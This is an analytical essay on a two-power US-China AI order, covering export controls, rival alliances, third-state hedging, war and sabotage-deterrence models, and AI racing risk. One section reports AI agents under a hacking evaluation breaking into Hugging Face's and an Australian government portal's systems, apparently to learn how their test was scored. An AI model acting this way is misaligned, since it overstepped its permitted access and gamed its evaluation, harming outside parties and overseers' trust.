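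Fewer members accepted a stricter commitment, the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed on 15 November. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) describes it as a pledge to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "hostile actors". The declaration does not name China, but China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". No EU country signed, not even the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

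The United States also has a programme to export complete AI systems. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) asks groups of companies to offer packages that include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American. Chinese companies cannot be members or local subcontractors, and the government will not approve packages with Chinese open-weight models. In exceptional cases a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models, but only for its own country. The agency has said it wants the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values". Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

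Approval of a package doesn't guarantee an export licence for the chips in it, and a new rule has made licences more important. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that since 19 November 2026, advanced American chips have needed a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the UAE, with some exceptions. They also need one to go to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will supply companies headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small for a data centre.

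Singapore and the UAE had signed the San Francisco Declaration only days earlier. The same rule immediately disrupts chip designers based in Israel, another signer, unless they already have approval. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* reports that the head of Israel's AI directorate said at the signing that sovereignty comes through "deep alliances". In March the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, noted that Pax Silica came with no licensing requirements yet. Joining the American group may bring benefits, but it does not exempt a country from American controls.

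China's counterpart is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members after later additions, including Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, South Africa, Ethiopia and Serbia. WAICO's main tasks are training, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. It claims to be open to any state.

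Belonging to both Pax Silica and WAICO, as Kazakhstan does, is easier because the two groups offer different things. Pax Silica deals with who makes and receives hardware. WAICO deals mostly with skills and rules, and its stated priorities don't include a promise to supply members with chips. The new American licensing rules don't closely follow membership of either group, since they apply to two Pax Silica members and three WAICO members. For most of these countries, American officials justify the rules by citing the risk that chips will end up in China.

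### What can a supplier take back?

A patron's power over an AI customer depends on what it can withdraw and how quickly.

| Input | Effect of a cut-off | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing or a model on foreign servers | Service stops at once | Its own data, if it has copies |
| New chips | It can't expand or replace hardware | The chips it has, until they fail |
| Updates and support | Its systems stop improving | The current version, if it runs locally |
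| Open weights it has downloaded | None on that copy | The model |

Third states can't play the United States and China against each other if both keep their best AI models at home. In June 2026, the United States showed how quickly it can cut off access. The Commerce Department made Anthropic disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including citizens of Pax Silica members. The ban was brief, according to Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026), but the next month Reuters reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to some of China's advanced AI.

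Building a data centre at home protects a country only partly, because foreign models need regular updates and the chips come from supply chains under American control (Winter-Levy and Leicht, *The AI Divide*, 2026). The November rule extends this control to some chips that customers already have. A foreign data centre needs American permission to start using them to serve Chinese companies above the threshold (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The United States cannot easily remove the chips, but it can refuse to sell the owner more.

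Winter-Levy and Leicht also write that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities as they can stockpile weapons or fuel. This is true of a model that runs on someone else's servers, but a government can store a copy of an open-weight model and use it for as long as it has working computers, whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides.

A downloaded model keeps its abilities but falls behind newer ones. If an open-weight model is four months behind the best closed models when a country downloads it, and the country gets no newer one, it will be 28 months behind after two years. If a tenth of the country's remaining chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would have about 59 percent left after five years. A cut-off would therefore weaken a well-prepared country slowly instead of stopping its systems overnight, which might give it time to find another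 supplier or negotiate.

### Do the Cold War conditions hold in AI?

Distance protects third states much less than it did during the Cold War. The Soviet Union could send tanks into Budapest far more easily than into Belgrade, but the United States can deny a chip licence to Brazil as easily as to Canada. Withholding technology is also cheaper and less bloody than invading, so a patron may be more willing to do it. Winter-Levy and Leicht cite reports that in December 2025 the United States suspended a technology deal with Britain, one of its closest allies, in a dispute over food standards.

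Size and position still give some third states bargaining power. India has a huge market, and the Gulf states have money and energy that AI companies need. Countries have the most bargaining power when they control something the great powers need continuously, such as the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML. Winter-Levy and Leicht contrast this with valuable training data, which gives a country no more bargaining power once sold. But the Netherlands would find it hard to carry out a threat to stop supplying machines, because it depends on American protection and ASML depends on American parts.

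Countries can switch suppliers more easily for AI models than for hardware, and they are more likely to have a rival offer. A company can often replace one model with another in weeks, and Chinese open-weight models are good enough to be a serious alternative. But Huawei's output of AI chips is tiny next to Nvidia's, and Chinese companies want most of it. A government can therefore credibly threaten to use a Chinese model instead of an American one, but a threat to fill a large data centre with Chinese chips is much less believable. In hardware, many countries today are closer to Egypt after 1967, when it depended on Soviet arms, than to Egypt in 1955, when it could turn to the Soviet bloc for weapons the West wouldn't sell it.

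### Hedging, pooling and national models

Hedging means keeping ties with both powers to avoid depending completely on either. Winter-Levy and Leicht's examples are Malaysia and much of Southeast Asia, which seek AI investment from both the United States and China. Hedging is easy while markets stay open, but the November rule makes it harder to hedge by renting American computing power to Chinese companies. Data centres that already rent them large amounts have 90 days to get a licence, and the Commerce Department has said it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion.

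Third states may still be able to combine American chips with Chinese models. As the law firms describe it, the rule restricts computing power for Chinese companies, not a local company's use of a Chinese model it has downloaded. A Malaysian bank could therefore run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips without depending fully on either country. The American export programme excludes such models from its own packages, but its requirements apply to suppliers and don't stop a buyer from running a second system separately. Washington could close this gap by making chip licences depend on which models customers use.

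A state that relies on open weights still depends on others to keep releasing them. Chinese companies have commercial reasons to do so while they are trying to win users, but Beijing could stop them. The models might also contain flaws or biases that a foreign user can't detect. Open weights are therefore better as insurance against a cut-off than as a complete national strategy.

National models could reduce this dependence. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but Winter-Levy and Leicht find that American and Chinese systems remain more capable and see no sign that the gap is narrowing. They warn that a half-funded effort could leave a country paying for models that few people want to use. Al Majalla reports The Economist's more hopeful view that even a partly independent AI industry makes a country harder to coerce. The bargaining logic supports this view, because a fallback good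 enough only for hospitals and tax offices still limits the damage from a cut-off.

Al Majalla adds that Britain, France, China and several other countries built their own nuclear weapons during the Cold War without ending the dominance of the two superpowers. But those weapons did make their owners safer, and even an old nuclear missile can still deter an attack. An old AI model may be of little use against a rival's newer one in hacking or in business. Whether national models are a good investment for a middle power therefore depends on whether customers and armies can make do with second-best AI or always need the best.

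Middle powers could also pool their resources. Waltz objected to pooled nuclear arsenals on the grounds that no government would let another decide on their use. This objection is weaker for AI because once several countries have trained a model together, each can keep its own copy and use it without asking the others. The countries would still have to agree on where to build the data centres and who gets to use the chips first, and most of the chips would be designed in America.

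The EU has made the largest attempt at pooling resources. Its InvestAI initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion (Yurieva 2026, *Who moves next in the global AI race?*), which is less than American private investors put into AI in 2025 alone. Yurieva notes that non-European companies own much of the new infrastructure in Europe. In 2025, European private equity and venture capital firms put $6.8 billion into AI companies at home and $6.21 billion into American ones. Part of Europe's problem is therefore that its own investors expect better returns elsewhere, which joint public projects have limited power to change.

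Siding with one power is the remaining option, and Winter-Levy and Leicht think Britain has chosen it. It probably gives the best access while relations are good. But a fully committed country can no longer plausibly turn to the other power, so its patron has less reason to treat it well. When India signed the Pax Silica declaration, the American official in charge said "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026). He meant dependence on others, but the June ban on Anthropic's models suggests that members should also consider their dependence on the United States.

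### Does accepting two camps help to create them?

Winter-Levy and Leicht warn that competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind. They say the two have 70 percent of the world's top machine-learning researchers and 90 percent of its computing power, though Epoch AI's figures suggest a somewhat lower share of computing power. More computing power leads to better models, which attract more users and bring in money for still more computing power. Countries outside this cycle would lose access to AI if either government changed its mind, but would face job losses and AI-assisted crime whether or not they used it. Winter-Levy and Leicht call the possible result "technological vassalage", but think countries can avoid it by securing access and finding a role that the great powers can't easily replace.

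*The Bipolar Trap* (2026), an essay in the magazine The Diplomat, argues that the greater danger is accepting a two-power order as settled while it can still be challenged. If officials and journalists keep asking whether a country will choose Washington or Beijing, an independent policy starts to look like indecision. Governments then pick a side early to avoid being left out, and their choices create the camps that everyone expected. This could happen even if the two powers stay at peace. According to Al Majalla, the economist Diane Coyle similarly argues that middle powers can make AI more multipolar by refusing to treat it as a two-sided contest.

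The essay's argument is convincing about bloc polarity. Alliances depend heavily on what governments expect one another to do, so a widespread belief in two camps could help create them. The argument is much weaker about power polarity, because a country like Brazil can't gain a chip industry by doubting that the world is bipolar. Winter-Levy and Leicht are mostly right about how unequal capabilities are, but such inequality can exist without two closed camps, as it did in the early 1970s.

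The current memberships don't look like two closed camps. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. The EU joined Pax Silica while funding its own chips and models. India, a founder of the Non-Aligned Movement, is in the American group, and Indonesia, which hosted the Bandung Conference, is in the Chinese one. Neither has had to stop dealing with the other side. Yurieva thinks the EU will probably keep its double position, though she does not rule out two competing camps or a further split into regional groups. Closed camps would become much more likely if either power made its offer exclusive, for instance if Washington refused chips to WAICO members.

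## Would rivalry between two AI powers be peaceful?

Third states can deal with both Washington and Beijing only while the two are at peace. In 2022, Kupchan predicted a "Cold Peace" between them. His reasons were mostly Waltz's: each government has one main rival, relies mainly on its own strength and could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He also expected them to compete much more economically than militarily. Even with Taiwan in dispute, he thought the risk of war was very low in the near term and low in the medium term.

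Stability here means the absence of such a war. Kupchan wrote before ChatGPT appeared, so his reasons need checking again now that AI may become a major source of power.

### Which reasons for peace still hold?

The easiest condition to meet is that each power knows its main opponent, since no third country comes close to the United States and China in AI. But a government may still not know who carried out a particular cyberattack, and if it expects trouble from its main rival, it may blame that rival too quickly.

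AI capabilities are harder to see than nuclear ones were in the Cold War. Satellites can photograph missile silos and large data centres, but they can't show what the models inside a data centre can do. Segal warns that a breakthrough could surprise even the government of the country where it happens. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing these methods could help each side judge the models the other sells, but not the ones the other keeps secret.

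The two countries are mostly not self-reliant. China needs foreign chips and chip-making machines, and the United States needs Chinese minerals. On 24 November 2026, China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in semiconductors and weapons. The extension lasts only two months, and a separate ban on exports to the US military stayed in force, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

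Dependence makes war more expensive, but Copeland argued in a later book, *Economic Interdependence and War*, that this helps keep the peace only while governments expect trade to continue. A dependent government that expects to be cut off has a reason to act before that happens. A series of two-month extensions gives neither side much confidence in future trade. Both are trying to become less dependent, and Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it wanted to build its own.

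The nuclear condition still holds. When Kupchan wrote, China had roughly 350 warheads and seemed likely to have 1,000 by 2030. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, independently of the others, it would have only a 3 percent chance of destroying all 350 and about one chance in 23,000 of destroying all 1,000.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. If AI found a general way to track submarines, or if one cyberattack disabled the whole command system, a single success would expose many weapons at once. In *Understanding change in times of crises*, He, Wivel and colleagues (2026) expect nuclear deterrence to keep US-Chinese competition from becoming a major war. They accept that this could change if one power had a foolproof offensive weapon, but think that is unlikely soon because advanced technology spreads quickly.

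### Why fast shifts in power are dangerous

The remaining condition is that power should shift slowly. AI puts this one in the most doubt, and its failure could undermine the others.

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained how a commitment problem can lead two governments into a war that both would prefer to avoid, even if neither misjudges the other. A rising state would like to promise its rival a good deal in the future, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and under anarchy nobody can make it keep the promise.

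Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war would keep all of them for good. Let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning a war now and *q* its chance next year. Let δ be how much it values next year relative to this year, and let *c* be its cost of war, measured in years of benefits. The rising state can offer everything it has this year. From next year on, it will offer only enough to stop the declining state from fighting. The declining state then prefers war now if

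*p* − δ*q* > (1 − δ) + *c*(1 − δ)²

For example, let *p* be 0.6, δ be 0.95 and *c* be 4. At this value of δ, receiving all the benefits forever is worth 20, so war now is worth 0.6 × 20 − 4, or 8. If the declining state's chance of winning will fall to 0.4 next year, war will then be worth only 4. Waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 4, or 4.8, so the declining state attacks now.

If the declining state's chance of victory instead falls by the same total over ten years, two percentage points at a time, waiting one year is worth up to 1 + 0.95 × 7.6, or 8.22, which is slightly better than war. The same is true in each later year, so the state never attacks. The rising state can always offer enough to make up for one more year of decline. With these numbers, it could not do so if the chance of victory dropped by more than about three points in the first year.

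Robert Powell showed in 2006 that the same problem is behind several other explanations of war. In each of them, a state stands to lose more in a short time than its rival can give it in compensation. One case is bargaining over things that affect future power, such as strategic territory. AI chips also affect future power. If the United States sold China better chips to calm a dispute, it would also make China stronger in the next one.

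Even a possible decline can lead a state to choose war. Suppose the state's chance of winning will probably stay at 0.6, but a breakthrough by its rival next year might leave it with nothing. With the numbers above, war becomes the better choice once the probability of that breakthrough exceeds about 8 percent.

Nuclear weapons change the result. If *c* is more than 12 in this example, war now is worth less than nothing, and the declining state would rather give up all the benefits than fight. Fast shifts in power should therefore rarely cause a deliberate war between two countries that can destroy each other. The danger returns if a state thinks AI will soon make its nuclear force vulnerable, because it would then expect to lose its protection along with its bargaining power. It might also fear something worse than losing the benefits, such as conquest.

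How fast AI will shift power is very uncertain. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) proposes treating AI as a change to the sources of national power, including economic and political capacity, rather than as another weapon. Countries usually take years to turn those sources into military strength, because they have to build factories and train soldiers. Hacking ability could improve much faster, because a country can use a new model as soon as it has the computers to run it.

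Peace also depends heavily on how easily the follower can catch up. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes eight possible futures, based on whether AI reaches superintelligence, whether rivals can copy breakthroughs quickly, and whether China is racing for the frontier. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and in the essay's account it can also improve itself. If it is possible and hard to copy, even a narrow lead could be decisive. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only a short time, which suggests that copying has been fairly easy so far.

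Either government could come to believe that it is in decline. China might fear an American breakthrough, while the United States might fear that China will catch up and then use its larger industrial base to pull ahead. In the autumn of 2026, American confidence seemed to be making talks easier. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks President Trump felt freer to approve the talks because he believed the United States was ahead.

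### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

A state that fears a rival's AI breakthrough could try to stop the project without starting a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that this possibility already deters states from racing for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

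Their argument goes as follows:

- A state starts a project that could give it superintelligence before anyone else.
- Its rivals are in danger whether the project succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, one state may dominate them. If its builders lose control of the system, everyone may suffer.
- The rivals find out through spying, and try to slow the project with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of the model.
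- If that fails, they can attack power stations or cooling systems more openly, and finally bomb the data centres.
- The first state expects all this, so it doesn't try to win alone. It has a reason to accept limits and inspections instead.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted governments to make this arrangement safer by agreeing on what would provoke each kind of attack and by building data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

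The threat of sabotage is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack but has to sabotage a rival's AI project successfully before it is finished. Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that states might not see a breakthrough coming, especially if it came from a better algorithm that needed no huge new data centre. Peter Wildeford doubted that sabotage would reliably stop a determined country, which could keep copies of its models and spread its work over many sites.

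The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, supports Wildeford's doubt. The computer worm destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on to enrich more uranium than before.

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Let *G* be what a state gains if its project succeeds, *L* what it loses if a rival sabotages the project, and *x* the chance that sabotage works. The threat deters the state only if

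*x* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If success is worth ten times as much as the loss from sabotage, *x* has to be above 91 percent. If rivals would detect the project 80 percent of the time and stop it in 80 percent of those cases, *x* is only 64 percent. Threatening heavier punishment would raise *L*, but it would also make the confrontation more dangerous.

Another problem is deciding when to attack. AI improves in many small steps, so there may be no obvious moment when an ordinary project becomes a bid for dominance. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that MAIM needed clearer limits before it could deter anyone. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without perfect detection or exact limits, as it did with nuclear weapons. They proposed watching for the point when AI systems do AI research with little human help.

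The reply is reasonable, since a leader may hold back from a project that has even a moderate chance of provoking an attack. But an unclear limit was safer in the Cold War because neither side had to strike first to protect itself. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may lose its only chance to stop its rival. The theory therefore explains why one power might attack the other's data centres more convincingly than it shows that neither will. Bombing a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would also mean attacking the home territory of a nuclear power.

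### What happens to safety in a race?

Even if nobody attacks, two rivals may build dangerous AI because each is in a hurry. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams try to build a powerful AI, and only the winner gets to use it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if it wins. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so being careful slows a team down.

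A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins safely, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Let *n* be the number of teams, and suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. A large μ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. The winner's safety level, which can't go above 1, depends on what the teams know:

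- If they know nobody's capability, even their own, *s* = μ/(*ne*).
- If each knows only its own capability, *c*, then *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).
- If they know everyone's, *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between the two most capable teams.

The following probabilities of disaster come from putting μ = 1 into these equations and averaging over the possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
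|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Two teams are safer than five in every column, which supports the case for two powers. But when each team knows only its own capability and enmity is below about 0.14, going from two teams to three slightly lowers the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two and can therefore take more care.

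But the number of teams may affect how hostile they are. Deutsch and Singer's argument about divided attention suggests that two powers would be more hostile than several. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the risk depends on the number of teams (*n*) multiplied by their enmity (*e*), so going from four teams to two would not reduce the risk if it also doubled their enmity from 0.5 to 1.

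Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised that knowledge can increase the danger. A team that knows it is nearly level with its rival has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows neither side's capability can't tell whether that would make the difference. Full knowledge is especially harmful when capability matters a lot. With two teams, μ = 4 and *e* = 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, about 8 percent if each knows only its own, and about 23 percent if each also knows its rival's.

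If the United States and China could see each other's capabilities, a war by miscalculation would be less likely, but a close race could become more reckless. Openness about safety measures would be different, because each side could make its own caution depend on the other's. The model leaves this out because every team chooses once, at the same time, and cannot make agreements. A real agreement to slow down would still be fragile because, according to the essay published by Kritik Bakis, the two governments distrust each other, would struggle to check compliance, and could gain a great deal by cheating.

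A race between two AI powers can have more than two competitors, because several American companies compete with one another, as do several Chinese ones. Each might cut corners to beat a domestic rival even if the other country dropped out. To get the safety benefit of having only two powers, the governments would have to restrain their own companies as well as each other.

### Are the two countries running the same race?

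Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under President Biden, argues in QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas at once rather than in a single race: the best models, computing power, the technology that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one area does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most likely result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies sell the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper systems abroad and put AI into more machines.

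If Kahl is right, both the race model and the argument for MAIM exaggerate the danger. Coming second in AI models would be disappointing but survivable, so a government would have less reason to cut corners, sabotage its rival or start a war. Power would also shift more slowly, because a country has to build robots and persuade foreign customers one at a time.

His argument fits the evidence from 2026 fairly well, but it assumes that a lead in one area can't secure a lead in the others. A system that could do most research by itself might quickly improve chips, robots and weapons too. So the disagreement is largely about whether superintelligence is near, and governments have to act before they know the answer. A leader who sees even a one in ten chance of a decisive breakthrough may still act as if the rivalry were a race that one side could win.

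### When an accident looks like an attack

A crisis could also begin without either government wanting one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into an Australian government data portal.

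The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. For about a week, then, the US government could not have got a reliable explanation even from OpenAI.

Australia is an American ally, so nobody was likely to mistake the break-in for an act of war. If hundreds of coordinated intruders from American data centres had instead entered a Chinese power company's network during a dispute over Taiwan, the intrusion would have looked to Chinese analysts much like the start of a military campaign. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

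Analysts can reach different conclusions from the same evidence in calm and tense times. Suppose the intruders' odd behaviour is four times as likely in an accident as in an attack. If analysts initially put the chance of a deliberate attack at 10 percent, the evidence should lower their estimate to about 3 percent. If they started at 50 percent because of a crisis, the same evidence should lower it only to 20 percent, which is still alarming if the target is part of a nuclear command system.

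A hotline has limited value, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. To be believed, Washington would have to do something that a real attacker would avoid, such as shutting down the agents at once and handing over the records of what they did. The company would hold those records, and they might reveal commercial secrets or weaknesses in its models. The two governments would need to agree before an incident on what to share, because a few hours during one would not be enough time.

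Accidents with military AI could be worse. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said China's armed forces want to use AI to decide faster than their opponents, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on its recommendations. He also said there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. Nobody yet knows how likely such a war is. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can attack outside systems without anyone ordering them to, but none led to a confrontation between states.

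### What have the two governments agreed?

American and Chinese leaders have accepted that they share some of these risks. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026 and agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase comes from Soviet-American diplomacy, and Tribune's *Bipolar world order is here to stay* (2026) treats it as an American admission that China is an equal, though that may read too much into one phrase. China's account of the meeting included a warning that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict, while the American account didn't mention Taiwan. Both governments could therefore endorse stability without agreeing about Taiwan, the dispute most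 likely to end it.

Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held a first discussion of AI in September, during trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The announcement didn't specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

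Some Chinese participants wanted to fill these gaps. Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary, which drew on conversations with people close to the talks, called for a shared definition of a major risk, deadlines for reporting a model that escapes control, and consequences for failing to report. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent named similar topics, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

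Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This rule goes well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but no written statement from the talks includes it. In its own account, China said only that the technology should stay under human control. Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The rule might allow a commander to approve a machine's whole list of targets in a minute.

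On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). He had previously argued that regulation would help China win. But the rivalry continued, and Washington issued its new chip-licensing rule the same week.

The leaders had promised a formal AI exchange in November, separate from their meeting in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. It is unclear whether it took place. The AI talks grew out of the trade negotiations, so a trade dispute could interrupt them. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

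## Could a two-power AI order become permanent?

As long as the United States and China can each resist the other, neither can decide alone how the whole world will be governed. This is the main protection a two-power order offers against lock-in. If one of them builds a terrible political system, people elsewhere can still live under a different one, and the terrible one may eventually fail or change, as the Soviet system did.

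This protection could fail in three ways. One power could outgrow the other and dominate alone. Both could survive but make their own spheres of influence almost impossible to change. Or they could agree to rule the rest of the world together. Stability here means both that the order lasts and that no single state dominates.

### Could one power outgrow the other?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The importance of such a lag depends on how fast AI, and the economy that uses it, is growing. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, with output doubling every *D* months, and one is *L* months behind. The leader then always has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's output.

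| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a six-month lag | Lag that would keep the advantage at 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | About 2 weeks |

The Soviet Union competed with the United States for decades despite having an economy less than half the size, so a 1.4-fold or even twofold advantage is compatible with having two poles, though a 64-fold advantage probably isn't.

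While growth is still speeding up, the table exaggerates the gap, because the follower is repeating an earlier, slower part of the leader's path. Suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the leader's next doubling will take a month, a country six months behind is a quarter of the leader's size, not one sixty-fourth. To gain a 64-fold advantage, the leader would have to keep doubling every month for six months, or accelerate further. A short burst of rapid growth is therefore much less dangerous than a long one.

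The calculation also assumes that both countries want the same kind of AI. The American think tank CNAS (2026) considers how far China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, rather than useful but less capable systems. If China mostly wants the less capable systems, a lag in months is weak evidence of where the two countries will end up.

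A country could also pull ahead because it is bigger. The fullest version of this argument is in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. With AGI, a country could turn its output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. If it starts with output *Y*₀ and *k* sets the speed, its output after time *t* is

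*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

At market exchange rates, America's economy is about 1.5 times as large as China's. In a model where the larger economy grows faster, America's would be about 6 times as large as China's by the time its output had grown tenfold, and about 55 times as large after its output had grown a hundredfold. But China's economy is the larger one when adjusted for price differences between the countries, so in the same model China would pull ahead. The model also leads to infinite output, so it can only describe growth until some physical limit stops it. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

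Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could outgrow it if they all traded with one another. Third states could therefore help the weaker power keep competing by continuing to trade with it. Forethought concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States might reach about 70 percent with an AI lead, if its position improved as much as Britain's did during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

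Copying is a bigger obstacle. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it and publishing a graph of its performance. A leader that wanted to stop copying would have to keep its companies from making many profitable sales. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI might earn the most by directing German factories to build new robots, and those robots would be in Germany.

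A LessWrong forum reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks will become rare once AI replaces human researchers, because no human will know the secrets. This may be true of AI model designs, but a rival can still buy a robot or a chip and take it apart.

Physical production also limits the leader's advantage. Forethought estimates that factories, machines and other physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, though it thinks they might eventually double in weeks. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead would give the leader only about 1.4 times as much physical capital as its rival. The leader might be far ahead in software but only slightly ahead in factories. The main danger is that the leader would use its software to speed up its factories or disable its rival's weapons before the rival caught up.

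Even a huge lead could be temporary, because the follower would catch up once the leader ran out of technology to discover. Researchers at Forethought think the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes (less than a billionth reaches Earth). A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy and keep it. They have also discussed whether the United States could lock rivals out of space once SpaceX's Starship rocket is in service, when the country might have around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity.

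Forethought leaves war out of its analysis, but a country whose share of world output had fallen to 2 percent could still have nuclear weapons. Growth alone would therefore not necessarily give one state control of the world, and it could lead to war if the rival expected its nuclear weapons to become useless.

### How could AI preserve an institution?

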